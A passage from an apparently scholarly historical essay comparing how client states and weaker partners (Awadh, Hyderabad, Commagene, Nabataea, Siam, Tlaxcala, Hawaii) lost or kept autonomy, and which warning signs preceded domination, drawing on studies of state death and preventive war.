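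In an earlier paper, *Commitment and Conquest* (2009), Oak and Swamy pointed out that the Company's military strength alone might have united other states against it. They thought the Company avoided this because Indian rulers trusted its promises more than one another's. In a 2010 version, they more cautiously called the Company's credibility imperfect but essential.

Parliament could in principle ease the commitment problem that Fearon described, because it could punish Company officials who broke Parliament's rules. Awadh's experience partly supports this. Macpherson kept the second brigade there after the Act had passed, but Cornwallis's figure of 50 lakh then held for almost ten years. A ruler watching Awadh in 1790 would have seen the Company's demands fall and then stay level.

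But Parliament answered to British voters, not to Indian rulers, and it was months away by ship. Wellesley used the threat of French influence to justify a much more aggressive policy. In 1799 the Company destroyed Tipu's government with the help of Hyderabad, which was by then a client state. The rulers may have judged the Company's intentions correctly in 1790 but been unable to foresee who would govern it eight years later.

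Indian rulers also had to weigh the Company against closer enemies. If the nizam had rejected its troops in 1798, he might have faced the Marathas again without help. The historian Tirthankar Roy, quoted in Open, goes further, saying that many Indians preferred British rule to Indian alternatives because they didn't trust other Indians. That may be true of some bankers and princes, but it doesn't fit Awadh, whose nawab had lost a war to the Company before he began to pay it. Oak and Swamy studied one set of negotiations, so their work doesn't show how well rulers elsewhere understood the danger.

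### Did the Company simply have a better army?

J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. According to the summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, Europeans expanded in Asia by deferring to strong local powers and taking control of seas that those powers mostly ignored. The historian Sarah Kinkel, reviewing Sharman's book, takes from it that Europeans could dictate terms by force only for a fairly short time.

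This fits most of the Company's history in India. Aurangzeb had beaten it easily. As late as 1779 the Marathas forced one of its armies to give in at Wadgaon, and the next year Mysore destroyed another at Pollilur. But by 1801 the Company was dictating terms to much of India. A reviewer for StrategyPage complains that Sharman doesn't properly explain how this happened.

Historians who stress money and organisation explain these later years better. Roy notes that the Company could pool a great deal of capital and work steadily with Indian agents and brokers. After 1765 it also had Bengal's taxes, and by the 1790s its revenue was larger than any Indian state's. If it lost an army, it could pay for another, much as Athens could keep sending ships to Samos.

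Little of the difference between the Company's troops in Awadh and the nawab's lay in the soldiers themselves. In October 1797 the Company's force there numbered 10,741, including a regiment about to arrive, and only about 1,600 were Europeans. The rest were Indians, and Awadh was one of the Company's main recruiting grounds. The nawab could hire from the same population, but his men served under scattered local officials who often kept the men's pay for themselves. The Company drilled its soldiers, put them under a single command and paid them regularly, partly with the nawab's money.

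Sa'adat Ali yielded in 1801 and Samos surrendered in 439 BCE because they faced superior force, but in both cases payments from weaker allies had helped to create that force. The payments mattered more in the Aegean, where the allies may have begun with more ships than Athens. The Company had beaten Awadh at Buxar before Awadh paid for a single brigade, and the alliance then made it much harder for Awadh to catch up.

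## Why some client states were annexed and others survived

The East India Company annexed what was left of Awadh in 1856, but neither it nor the British government that replaced it ever annexed Hyderabad. Awadh and Hyderabad had both been loyal and dependent allies, so neither loyalty nor dependence can explain why only Hyderabad survived, lasting until 1948. Rome also annexed some of its partners and kept others. Siam and the Mexican province of Tlaxcala show two other ways a weaker partner could survive.

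### What a friendly king gave and received

Rome controlled much of the Near East through local kings whom it recognised as allies and friends of the Roman people. Historians usually call them client kings, but Braund (1984), in *Rome and the Friendly King*, preferred the Roman term. He examined what these kings did in practice, from their education among Romans to the wills in which some left their kingdoms to Rome.

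A friendly king kept the peace with Rome and its other allies, followed Rome's lead in foreign policy, and sent soldiers when Rome went to war. According to Kaizer and Facella's *Introduction*, there is no good evidence that Rome taxed these kingdoms regularly, except perhaps Judaea, and Rome seldom interfered in how they were run. In return, the king got protection against his neighbours and rivals at home. Herod the Great, whom Rome had made king of Judaea, paid Mark Antony a large bribe to execute the last king of the previous dynasty, because many people in Jerusalem still wanted him back.

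The Roman jurist Proculus argued that a people bound by treaty to respect Rome's superiority was still free, just as a client is free although he ranks below his patron. The historian Tacitus more bluntly called kings instruments of subjection.

Rome's influence over successions grew with its power. In the second and first centuries BCE, a few kings without suitable heirs left their kingdoms to Rome, as Attalus III of Pergamum did in 133 BCE. After 31 BCE, when Augustus became sole ruler of the Roman world, a new king needed the emperor's approval. Herod's son Archelaus avoided using the royal title until Augustus confirmed him. Around 9 BCE, Aretas IV took the throne of Nabataea, a kingdom centred on Petra in modern Jordan, without asking Augustus first. Augustus was angry, but he accepted Aretas's gifts and let him remain king.

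Emperors had other ways to keep kings dependent. Many princes grew up in Rome, partly as hostages. Emperors also gave some kings land that their families had never ruled. Kaizer and Facella suggest that they may have done this because a king with little local support needed Rome more. When Agrippa I of Judaea invited several other kings to Tiberias in the early 40s CE, the Roman governor of Syria broke up the meeting, apparently because he saw their closeness as a threat. Emerson recommended that weaker partners form coalitions, and these kings were natural members of one.

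### Commagene and Nabataea

Commagene was a small kingdom in what is now southeastern Turkey. Its capital, Samosata, guarded an easy crossing of the Euphrates, which separated the Roman Empire from its main rival, Parthia. When King Antiochus III died in 17 CE, two groups sent embassies to Rome, one asking for a new king and the other for direct Roman rule. Ancient writers disagree about which group was larger. Speidel concludes in *Early Roman Rule in Commagene* that no heir had enough authority to hold the country together. The emperor Tiberius put Commagene under direct rule, and Rome began to collect its taxes.

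In 38 the emperor Caligula gave the kingdom back to the royal family and added part of Cilicia. *The Life of Caligula*, by the Roman biographer Suetonius, reports that Caligula also repaid the new king, Antiochus IV, 100 million sesterces of revenue that the treasury had collected in the meantime. Cassius Dio's *Roman History* adds that Caligula soon took the kingdom away again and that his successor, Claudius, restored it. Speidel thinks these changes look like personal whims.

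Suetonius's figure of 100 million sesterces over 20 years suggests that Commagene was worth roughly 5 million a year to Rome. A legionary's basic pay was then 900 sesterces a year, so this sum would have paid about 5,500 men, or roughly one legion. Speidel estimates that the royal army had more than 5,000 men. If Rome annexed the kingdom and had to replace the king's army with a legion, the garrison would have used up most of the new revenue.

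Antiochus IV ruled as a loyal ally for about thirty years and sent thousands of soldiers to help Rome against the Jewish revolt of 66. In 72 the governor of Syria wrote to the emperor Vespasian that Antiochus was plotting with Parthia. Josephus writes in *The Wars of the Jews* that nobody found out whether the governor believed this or simply hated the king. Vespasian couldn't risk losing the crossing at Samosata and let the governor act as he saw fit. The governor, helped by two other kings friendly to Rome, invaded before Antiochus knew he was under suspicion.

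Antiochus refused to fight, hoping this would prove his innocence. His sons fought for a day without losing ground, but their soldiers gave up when their father fled. After Antiochus lost the kingdom, Vespasian gave him a large income, and a grandson became a Roman consul.

Nabataea lasted longer. It controlled desert routes that brought incense from southern Arabia, and it stayed a loyal ally until its last king, Rabbel II, died in 105. Roman troops occupied it the next year. *Economic and Military Aspects of Roman Provincialization* (Speidel, 2025) argues that Roman officials had already been checking cargoes at a Nabataean port for decades. Rome was collecting its 25 per cent tax on imports from the East while the Nabataeans paid for guarding the roads. This makes it harder to explain the annexation by the emperor Trajan's desire for money, since Rome then had to replace the Nabataeans'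 services with its own.

Speidel points out that the surviving texts hardly mention Rome's reasons for the takeover, so the evidence is too thin for his conclusion that a dispute over the succession made Roman intervention inevitable. Trajan may equally have been waiting for Rabbel to die, a view that Al-Otaibi (2016) quotes from an earlier scholar. Al-Otaibi also argues that the Nabataeans resisted with arms, contrary to the usual belief that the takeover was peaceful.

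The table sets these annexations beside two occasions when Rome chose to have a king.

| Event | Had a king just died? | Was there disorder? | Rome's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabataea, about 9 BCE | Yes | Yes, a struggle for power | Confirmed the new king |
| Commagene, 17 CE | Yes | Yes | Direct rule |
| Commagene, 38 and 41 | No | None recorded | Restored the kingdom |
| Commagene, 72 | No | No, only an alleged plot | Direct rule |
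| Nabataea, 106 | Yes | Possibly | Direct rule |

A king's death was a convenient time for the emperor to annex a kingdom, and disorder was a reason to, but neither forced him to do it. Augustus had both the opportunity and the reason in Nabataea, but let it remain a kingdom. Revenue wasn't decisive either, at least for Gaius and Claudius, who gave it up.

Frontier policy is probably the best explanation for the annexation of Commagene in 72. Rome had begun to station legions along the upper Euphrates in 70, and once it had its own soldiers on the river, it had less need of a king's army there. Vespasian also ended another small kingdom, Armenia Minor, at about the same time. The importance of the crossing at Samosata can't alone explain the date, because the crossing had always been important.

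Ish-Shalom (2021), in *Provincial Monarchs as an Eastern Arcanum Imperii*, doubts that Vespasian and his sons had a systematic plan to abolish the eastern kingdoms. He suggests that kingship gradually died out because supporting kings harmed the dynasty's image in Rome. If he is right, a friendly king could lose his throne because of public opinion in Rome, where he had no say, much as American domestic politics pushed Hawaii into a depression.

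### The doctrine of lapse

The East India Company also claimed the right to approve successions, and in the 1840s and 1850s it used this claim to annex states. A Hindu ruler without a son could adopt one, who would perform his funeral rites and inherit from him. Under the doctrine of lapse, the Company accepted that an adopted son could inherit the ruler's private property, but held that he couldn't inherit a dependent state without the Company's consent. If the Company refused, it treated the state as having "lapsed" and annexed it.

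The Company had used this argument before, but Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, applied it much more often. He began with Satara, in western India, whose ruler had adopted a boy shortly before dying in 1848. Nagpur, a far larger state, followed after its ruler died in 1853. The raja of Jhansi died the same year, leaving an adopted son and a widow, Lakshmibai, who asked the Company to recognise the boy. Dalhousie refused and gave her a pension.

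The doctrine depended on a distinction between the Company's allies and the states it had created or held as dependencies. The Company had set up Satara in 1818, after defeating the Marathas. When Dalhousie wanted to annex Karauli, a much older Rajput state, the Company's directors in London overruled him because they considered it a protected ally. A ruler's safety could therefore depend on how officials classified his state, and he could not challenge their decision in court.

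The economist Lakshmi Iyer used the doctrine of lapse to study how annexation affected ordinary people. The British tended to annex better farmland, so simply comparing annexed areas with princely states would mislead. But whether a ruler died without a natural heir in Dalhousie's time was closer to chance. In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010), Iyer used these deaths to separate the effects of British rule from those of the land, and found that directly ruled areas had fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence. People living under princes seem to have been better off in these respects, though the princes were still subject to British control.

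### Did the revolt make annexation too costly?

In May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut and marched to Delhi. The revolt spread across northern India and took more than a year to suppress. Some of its leaders had lost titles, land or income to the Company. The Company had refused Nana Saheb the pension of his adoptive father, the last Maratha chief minister, and he led the rebels at Kanpur. Lakshmibai took charge of Jhansi and died fighting in June 1858.

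That year the British government took over India from the Company. In a proclamation on 1 November, Queen Victoria said that she wanted no more territory and would respect the rights and dignity of the princes. Lord Canning, who had succeeded Dalhousie, then assured more than 150 rulers in writing that Britain would recognise their adopted heirs, which removed the legal basis for lapse.

One explanation is that the revolt had made annexation look too dangerous. The timing fits, and in Awadh the recent annexation had helped turn a mutiny into a much wider rising. But annexation didn't reliably lead to revolt. There was no rising on that scale in Nagpur or Satara, and many of the troops who defeated the rebels came from the Punjab, which Dalhousie had annexed after a war in 1849. Many mutineers were also angry about things that had little to do with princes, such as pay, overseas service and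 cartridges said to be greased with cow and pig fat.

The revolt also showed the British how useful the princes were. Most of the important ones, including the rulers of Hyderabad, Gwalior and Patiala, stayed loyal or at least kept out of it. Canning compared their states to a breakwater that had kept the revolt from becoming a single great wave. The revolt had frightened the British and made annexation look riskier, but most of the rulers who kept their thrones had taken no part in it.

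Later events are a better test, because they gave Britain the same kinds of excuse that Dalhousie had used. Britain spared three states that he would probably have annexed. In 1875 it deposed the ruler of Baroda for misgovernment, but let the widow of an earlier ruler adopt a boy to replace him. In 1881 it returned Mysore to an adopted heir after governing it directly for fifty years. In 1891 officials in Manipur executed several British officers, including the chief commissioner of Assam. Britain sent troops and hanged some of those responsible, then put a child from another branch of the royal family on the throne.

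This shows that British policy in India had changed, but Britain still wanted territory elsewhere and annexed the rest of Burma in 1886. In India it already held most of the richest land, so it had less to gain from taking more. The princes also governed a large area cheaply and, from the late nineteenth century, gave Britain conservative allies against Indian nationalists. Britain probably stopped annexing Indian states so suddenly because it feared another revolt, and these advantages help explain why it never resumed.

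More than 500 princely states, with about two fifths of India's land and roughly a quarter of its people, lasted until 1947. The larger ones made their own laws, collected their own taxes and ran their own courts, and some had their own coins and small armies. Hyderabad was about the size of Great Britain. Many of the smallest were little more than landed estates, where British officials handled most of the serious business.

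None of the princes could conduct their own foreign policy. Britain could limit their armies, supervise an underage ruler's education, and depose a ruler. When the nizam of Hyderabad claimed in the 1920s to be Britain's equal in internal affairs, the viceroy replied that no Indian ruler could negotiate with the British government on an equal footing. Britain still dominated the princes, although they were much safer from annexation than before. Their safety depended on Britain staying. After the British left in 1947, nearly all the states joined India or Pakistan within months, many under heavy pressure, and the Indian army took Hyderabad the following year.

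### Siam between two empires

Siam, now Thailand, kept its own foreign policy and was never fully a client state, but it gave up important powers. King Mongkut had watched Britain defeat China and seize part of Burma, and in 1855 he signed a treaty with the British envoy John Bowring. The treaty capped import duties at 3 per cent, let British merchants trade without going through royal monopolies, and put British subjects in Siam under the authority of their own consul. Siam soon signed similar treaties with other Western countries. Rice exports grew enormously, but Siam didn't regain full control of its tariffs until the twentieth century.

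Dealing with several countries didn't protect all the land Siam claimed. In July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way past the forts at the mouth of the Chao Phraya River and anchored at Bangkok. Britain, which had most of Siam's foreign trade, would not fight for Siam and advised it to accept the French terms. Three more treaties followed.

| Year | Main territory given up | Recipient | What Siam got |
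|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | Land east of the Mekong, most of modern Laos | France | An end to the French blockade |
| 1904 | Lao lands west of the Mekong | France | French withdrawal from the port of Chanthaburi |
| 1907 | Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon, now in Cambodia | France | The return of Trat, and authority over France's Asian subjects in Siam |
| 1909 | Kedah, Perlis, Kelantan and Terengganu, now in Malaysia | Britain | A £4 million railway loan and more authority over British subjects |

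"Lost territory" is slightly misleading. In *Siam Mapped* (1994), the historian Thongchai Winichakul pointed out that many of these places had been small states that paid tribute to more than one overlord. Siam was competing with France and Britain to turn loose claims into fixed borders, and to a Lao prince it was another expanding power.

The survival of Siam's core is usually explained by Britain and France wanting a buffer between their empires. In January 1896 they agreed that neither would send troops into the Chao Phraya basin without the other's consent. The agreement didn't cover the outer provinces, and all the land Siam gave up in 1904, 1907 and 1909 lay outside the protected area. That is good evidence that the agreement mattered, though both powers may have left out the places they already hoped to take.

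Internal reform is the main rival explanation. Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn, who ruled from 1868 to 1910, replaced hereditary local rulers with salaried officials, gradually ended slavery, and hired legal and financial advisers from several countries. He also avoided large foreign debts. These reforms made it harder for a foreign power to claim it had to step in to restore order or collect what Siam owed. They probably also helped Siam negotiate better terms later, because European governments were more willing to let their subjects appear before courts with modern legal codes.

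But the reforms can't easily explain why Siam's core survived the crisis of 1893, since the new provincial administration was only just beginning. Reform also failed to save the outer provinces, where Bangkok was extending the same system. Burma had modernised too, under King Mindon, and still lost its independence. His successor's dealings with France helped persuade Britain to annex Burma, so looking for a rival partner could make a weak state less safe. In 1893, Siam's position between the two empires seems to have mattered more than reform, though reform made it easier for both to leave the country alone afterwards.

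A state between rival powers can still be annexed. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves in the late eighteenth century. Britain and France could have made a similar bargain over Siam's Chao Phraya basin. They preferred to keep it as a buffer, partly because Britain could already trade there freely and dividing it would have given Britain a long border with French territory.

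### Tlaxcala and the Spanish Crown

Tlaxcala was a group of allied Nahua communities east of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. The Aztecs had surrounded Tlaxcala and largely cut off its supply of salt and cotton. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Tlaxcalans first fought him, then joined him. The alliance gave them a partner against an old enemy and gave him thousands of soldiers. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, which could probably have destroyed them but instead helped them return and take the city in 1521.

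The Tlaxcalans later said that Cortés had promised them a share of the conquests and freedom from tribute. They never received most of what they claimed, and Spain needed them much less once the Aztecs had fallen. They had to accept Christianity and Spanish sovereignty, but they kept their land and a Native governor and council. The Crown granted the labour and tribute of most conquered peoples to individual Spaniards, but it generally didn't do this to the Tlaxcalans. In 1535 it promised never to give the province away and granted its capital a coat of arms.

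The Tlaxcalans defended these privileges mainly by petition. Their nobles crossed the Atlantic several times in the sixteenth century to see the king, and the council commissioned paintings of Tlaxcalan warriors fighting beside Cortés. In 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle on Spain's dangerous northern frontier in return for exemption from tribute and the right to ride horses and carry arms.

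The Crown had its own interest in listening to the Tlaxcalans, since a province that answered directly to the king helped to keep the conquistadors and their heirs from becoming too powerful. The Tlaxcalans thus benefited from a division among the Spaniards. Their past services alone were not enough, as the case of the neighbouring town of Huejotzingo suggests. It had also helped Cortés, yet in 1560 its council wrote to the king that it faced a crushing tribute even though, unlike Tlaxcala, it had never fought the Spaniards.

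Tlaxcala's privileges eroded gradually, and no single act ended them. Tlaxcalans often found it easier to win a privilege in Spain than to get local officials to enforce it. Spanish ranchers moved in despite royal orders, and their cattle trampled crops. Epidemics killed most of Tlaxcala's people over the sixteenth century, leaving fewer to work the land or pay what the province owed. The colonial government made Tlaxcalans work in the nearby Spanish city of Puebla. The province had to send the Crown maize every year, supposedly as a mark of respect, and new taxes followed. In *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952), the historian Charles Gibson dated the most serious decline to the last decades of that century.

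Even so, Tlaxcala's people kept a recognised way to complain, and sometimes it worked. When the government put Tlaxcala under Puebla's control in the 1780s, they protested and had the decision reversed in 1793. Spain still dominated them by the definition used here, because they lived under Spanish rule for three centuries and couldn't leave. Tlaxcala is now one of Mexico's smallest states.

### Which conditions mattered

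Loyalty seems to have mattered less than the weaker partners hoped. Commagene and Nabataea stayed loyal until they were annexed, and Huejotzingo's early support for Cortés didn't protect it. Loyalty did help the Indian princes, but only after Britain had learned from a revolt how much damage disloyalty could cause.

The client states that survived usually had something that made keeping them more attractive than annexing them. Britain kept the Indian princely states because governing through them was cheap and because it remembered the rebellion of 1857. Siam separated the British and French empires, which preferred not to share a border. Tlaxcala helped the Spanish Crown restrain Spanish colonists. Commagene had once been useful to Rome because its king guarded the Euphrates with his own army, but it became less useful when Rome moved legions to the river. In each case the stronger side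 made the decision, and the weaker side could influence it only a little.

Client states were also safer when someone could restrain the people who wanted to annex them. The Company's directors stopped Dalhousie from annexing Karauli, the Spanish king could overrule settlers, and France and Britain restrained each other. Antiochus IV had nobody else to appeal to when the governor accused him and the emperor believed the charge. An orderly succession removed one excuse for annexation, although a stronger power could create that excuse by refusing to recognise an heir, as Dalhousie did.

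Four regions are too few to show how much each condition contributed, especially since they differ in almost every other way. The 500 princely states don't count as 500 separate cases, because a single change in British policy protected nearly all of them. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons within one region, such as between Baroda after 1857 and Jhansi before it, or between Siam's core and its outer provinces. These comparisons make it likely that the stronger side's costs and rivals mattered. They can't show how often such conditions save a weaker partner. That would require a list of client states chosen without regard to whether they survived.

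## Which signs came before the shift

Client states are only some of the partnerships in which one side lost control, so it is worth asking whether the same changes came first in all of them. Seven changes are plausible warning signs:

- a substitute appears for what the weaker side supplies
- the weaker side has fewer other partners to turn to
- it gives up its own means of defence or subsistence
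- the stronger side gains a say over its reproduction or the succession of its rulers
- the stronger side rewrites the terms alone
- the weaker side's debts grow
- disputes go to the stronger side's courts.

The table shows the earliest such sign that has a date, and the year from which the weaker side could no longer refuse or leave. Choosing that year usually takes some judgement. Hawaii's king failed to keep the United States out of Pearl Harbor in 1887, for example, but his sister could still turn down a worse offer in 1891, so the table uses 1893, when she was overthrown. For Tlaxcala it uses 1535, when the Spanish Crown promised never to give the province away, because the Crown evidently had the power to do so by then.

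| Case | Earliest dated sign | Refusal or exit no longer possible | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steppe horses | Herds become calmer under human selection, about 3000 BCE | About 2200 BCE | About 800 |
| Athens' allies | Some cities pay instead of sending ships, 478 BCE | About 470 BCE | 8 |
| Nabataea | Augustus decides whether to accept a new king, about 9 BCE | 106 CE | About 114 |
| Commagene | Tiberius settles the succession by ending the kingdom, 17 CE | 17 CE (restored in 38, annexed for good in 72) | 0 |
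| Tlaxcala | The Aztecs fall and Spain needs its ally less, 1521 | By 1535 | At most 14 |
| Awadh | The Company limits its army, 1768 | 1798 | 30 |
| Hyderabad | It disbands its best troops, 1798 | 1798 | 0 |
| Great Lakes nations | France gives up Canada, 1763 | 1815 | 52 |
| Hawaii | A treaty bars it from leasing ports to other powers, 1876 | 1893 | 17 |
| American farm horses | The purchasing power of a horse peaks, 1911 | Never possible; most farms no longer needed them by the early 1940s | About 30 |
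| Hudson Bay hunters | A chemical does the work of wearing pelts, 1730 | Not by 1870 | None in 140 years |
| Siam | British subjects come under their own consul, 1855 | Never | – |
| Village cats | None with a date | Never, for most cats | – |
| Honeyguides and fishing dolphins | Sugar and beehives replace wild honey, no date | Never | – |

In the nine cases that ended in domination, the median gap was 17 years, but the gaps ranged from zero to about eight centuries. They also depend on how we choose the dates. If we count to the first important refusal that failed, the gap falls from 17 years to 11 for Hawaii and from 30 to 11 for Awadh, because Awadh's nawab tried and failed to remove the second brigade in 1779.

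Some signs gave no warning. Hyderabad disbanded its French-trained force under the same agreement that brought in the East India Company's troops, so the force was gone by the time anyone could see the sign. Athens' allies had only about eight years of warning before Athens used force against the first city that tried to leave.

### False alarms

Five of the seven signs appeared at least once without domination following. Five partnerships did not end in domination in the years covered: those of the Hudson Bay hunters, Siam, cats, honeyguides and dolphins. A substitute appeared in two of them, since hatters no longer needed worn pelts and people could get sugar without a honeyguide. The stronger side rewrote the terms in two, when the Hudson's Bay Company drove a harder bargain after its 1821 merger and when French gunboats reached Bangkok in 1893. The hunters lost their rival buyer in that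 merger. Siam put up with foreign consular courts from 1855 and borrowed £4 million from Britain in 1909.

The other two signs produced no false alarms. Athens' allies, Awadh and Hyderabad gave up much of their own defence, Hawaii came to import most of its food, and all four lost control. But a sign that was right only half the time would still be right in all four cases one time in sixteen. The list also leaves out cases like Iceland, which has had no standing army since independence and joined NATO in 1949. It still won a series of fishing disputes with Britain, a much stronger ally, partly because NATO valued the base there.

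One partner's say over the other's reproduction or succession also looks like a perfect predictor of domination, partly because it is already a large part of it. But it was a poor guide to timing. Nabataea remained a kingdom for more than a century after Augustus considered whether to accept Aretas as its king.

The arrival of a substitute for a partner seems to be a better sign of coming abandonment than of coming domination. Engines arrived before farm horses lost their work, and plants that lost their fungal partners usually also gained new sources of nutrients. Among the nine dominated partners, the clearest case of a substitute is Commagene, where Roman legions began to arrive on the upper Euphrates two years before Rome finally annexed it. A partner that can be replaced is often left alone, unless the other side also wants its land.

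### Signs that change leverage and signs that reveal it

We can sort the signs by asking whether undoing one would have improved the weaker side's position. Losing a fleet, a second buyer or a unique skill reduces a side's bargaining power. If the Aegean cities had rebuilt their fleets together, Athens would have had to treat them more carefully. But when the stronger side rewrites the terms alone, the balance of power has usually shifted already. If the Company had politely negotiated its new terms with Awadh in 1775 instead of insisting on them, the nawab would have been no better able to refuse.

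There is some statistical evidence that the terms of US treaties with American Indians worsened long before the formal rules changed. For *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling digitised almost 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911 and used their wording to place them on a scale from milder to harsher. He found that the terms got harsher throughout the nineteenth century as the United States grew stronger, a conclusion he later summarised in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014). In 1871 Congress took away the president's power to negotiate treaties with tribes and, as American Indian magazine's *1871* recounts, declared that it would no longer recognise any tribe as an independent nation. Spirling found that this made little difference to the terms, so someone who waited for a formal change in the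 rules would have noticed the shift decades late.

Debt can both signal a shift toward domination and help cause it. Awadh's arrears showed that it could not resist the Company's claims, and they also gave the Company a reason to make more. Influence over succession can also bring the stronger side more power, because a ruler who owes his throne to that side has less reason to resist it. In 1798 the Company got higher payments from a nawab it had just put in power.

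Signs that only reveal a change are still useful because they are easy to see. People in Honolulu could not have measured how dependent the islands had become, but they could see whether the United States accepted a refusal. A weaker partner can learn something about its position by refusing a small request while a bad response would still do little harm.

### The deaths of states since 1816

In *State Death in the International System* (2004), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal used a much larger set of cases to study when states die. She counts a state as dead once it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, Awadh would have died in 1798, 58 years before the Company annexed the last of it.

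Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on Fazal's article, lists 50 deaths among 202 states since 1816, 35 of them violent. Fazal used a Cox model, which estimates how much a characteristic multiplies a state's risk of dying in any given year. According to the notes, buffer states, which lie between two long-standing rivals, were about 2.4 times as likely as other states to die violently and 3.1 times as likely to die in any way. The risk of violent death fell by about 94 per cent after 1945.

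A buffer state would probably survive for fifty years even if its yearly risk of violent death were 2.4 times that of an ordinary state. If an ordinary state has a 0.4 per cent chance of dying violently each year, its risk over fifty years is about 18 per cent, and a buffer state's is about 38 per cent.

Fazal attributes the deaths of buffer states to a commitment problem between the rivals on either side. Each rival might prefer to leave the buffer alone, but neither can trust the other to do so, and each fears that the other will seize it first. Britain and France avoided this problem in the core of Siam with their 1896 agreement.

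On Hudson Bay, by contrast, hunters did better when they had two rival buyers, probably because the rivals were competing for furs. A French trader who reached a hunting camp first could buy that year's furs, but the English could outbid him the next year. A power that seizes a mountain pass or a river crossing, however, keeps it from its rival and may later use it against that rival. So a second partner helps when both want something the weaker side can keep supplying, but can be dangerous when both want the weaker side's territory.

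In *How States Die* (2025), Douglas Lemke tested the buffer-state finding on a wider group of political entities, including those that hold territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. His chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* reports strong support for it. Lemke found no evidence that territorial disputes explain both why a state lies between rivals and why it dies. Buffer states lose more wars, which accounts for part of their higher death rate.

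More surprisingly, Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Leverage may still matter, because her measure adds up things like soldiers, population and industry, whereas Emerson defined one side's power by how much the other depends on it. A country's score on Fazal's measure could stay the same from one year to the next even if it had lost the only other buyer for its goods.

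The data also leave out many of the weaker partners that matter most here. The Correlates of War project's standard list includes a state before 1920 only if it had at least 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. That excludes Hawaii, which had fewer than 100,000 people in 1890, and the Indian kingdoms. For 1820 the list has only 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas. According to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, the political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count about 219 for the same year. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, which uses a different definition, counts 134 states in 1816 and finds that the number fell until 1912. For a 2007 book, Fazal widened the list by adding states that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France, as she explains in *State Membership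 in the International System*.

Those treaties gave little protection. Fazal (2022) writes in *The Return of Conquest?* that African and Asian states with only commercial treaties were more likely to lose their independence than states in Latin America and the Middle East where the colonial powers had embassies or consulates. But a government has less reason to open an embassy in a country it expects to conquer, so this difference doesn't show that embassies protected states. Hosting a diplomat didn't protect Hawaii, where the American minister helped to overthrow the queen.

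The dates in the table mark when a weaker side could no longer leave, but that need not be permanent. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, often after nationalist resistance. The data on state deaths count a state as alive in every year until it dies, so they are little help in studying the slow loss of control before those dates. They are better evidence about where a weak state is likely to be conquered.

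### Shifting power and the onset of war

Fearon's theory predicts that states are more likely to attack partners or rivals they expect to become stronger. Researchers can test this across many countries, but leaders act on what they expect, and most data cover only what happened. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts to stand in for leaders' expectations. When one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

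This supports the theory outside the laboratory, whereas Tingley's students were in a laboratory and knew the odds exactly. But a modern model's forecast may differ from what a minister believed at the time. Russia's leaders badly misjudged Japan in 1904, so accurate odds from a model would not have matched what they believed.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds that less likely but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. It also finds evidence, from pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. So debt can push a state to fight as well as to give way, at least when the state is strong enough to fight.

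Neither work can show how often a declining partner submits without a war. Such data count two states that never fight as peaceful, even if the weaker one signs away half its land after an ultimatum, as Awadh did in 1801. Slow shifts are less likely to provoke a fight, so studies of war will tend to miss partnerships in which control passed gradually.

### Cases chosen because of how they ended

Historians remember Awadh and Hawaii partly because they lost their independence. This makes any sign that preceded the loss look more reliable than it was. Suppose 20 of 100 partnerships ended in domination, and a certain sign appeared in 18 of those 20 and in 32 of the other 80. Anyone who studied only the 20 would find the sign in 90 per cent of them, but only 36 per cent of the 50 partnerships with the sign ended in domination.

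Ecologists have the same problem when they look for statistical warnings that a lake or a coral reef is about to collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance. Common warning signals gave more false positives in these systems than they should have, because systems selected for having collapsed also tend to be ones that happened to drift toward collapse beforehand. A kingdom that fell because its ruler died at a bad moment could also seem, in hindsight, to have shown warning signs.

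Even well-measured signals produce many false alarms. In simulations for *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), signals tuned to catch 90 per cent of collapses gave false alarms at a rate of 49 or 55 per cent, depending on the statistic used. Those conditions were close to ideal, and a historian usually has much less to work with, such as a few treaties and some account books.

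Knowing the outcome also changes how we judge the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them a particular outcome, and they thought it had been more likely from the start than people he told nothing did. Anyone who knows that Hawaii became American will likewise find it hard to read the treaty of 1876 as its signers did.

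The nine cases of domination are also not all independent, since they involve only six stronger sides. Rome, the East India Company and the United States each account for two cases. If Rome had a habit of annexing kingdoms when their rulers died, Commagene and Nabataea would both be examples of that one habit.

The stronger side usually kept the records. The Company's clerks wrote down debts, brigades and treaties, so those signs have exact dates, but nobody recorded the year in which villagers forgot how to make something. Signs that officials had reason to document will therefore seem to come first, even when people lost skills or food supplies earlier.

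### Could people act on what they saw?

There were usually warnings. Hawaii's kings heard them in 1868 and 1873, and each Aegean city could see that it was losing its fleet. But the people best placed to act early often had good reasons not to. Hawaii's planters stood to gain from a treaty, and no small city could have resisted Athens alone.

Those who acted late, such as Asaf-ud-Daula's ministers with their frontier battalions in 1785 and Tecumseh with his alliance, faced a partner strong enough to stop them.

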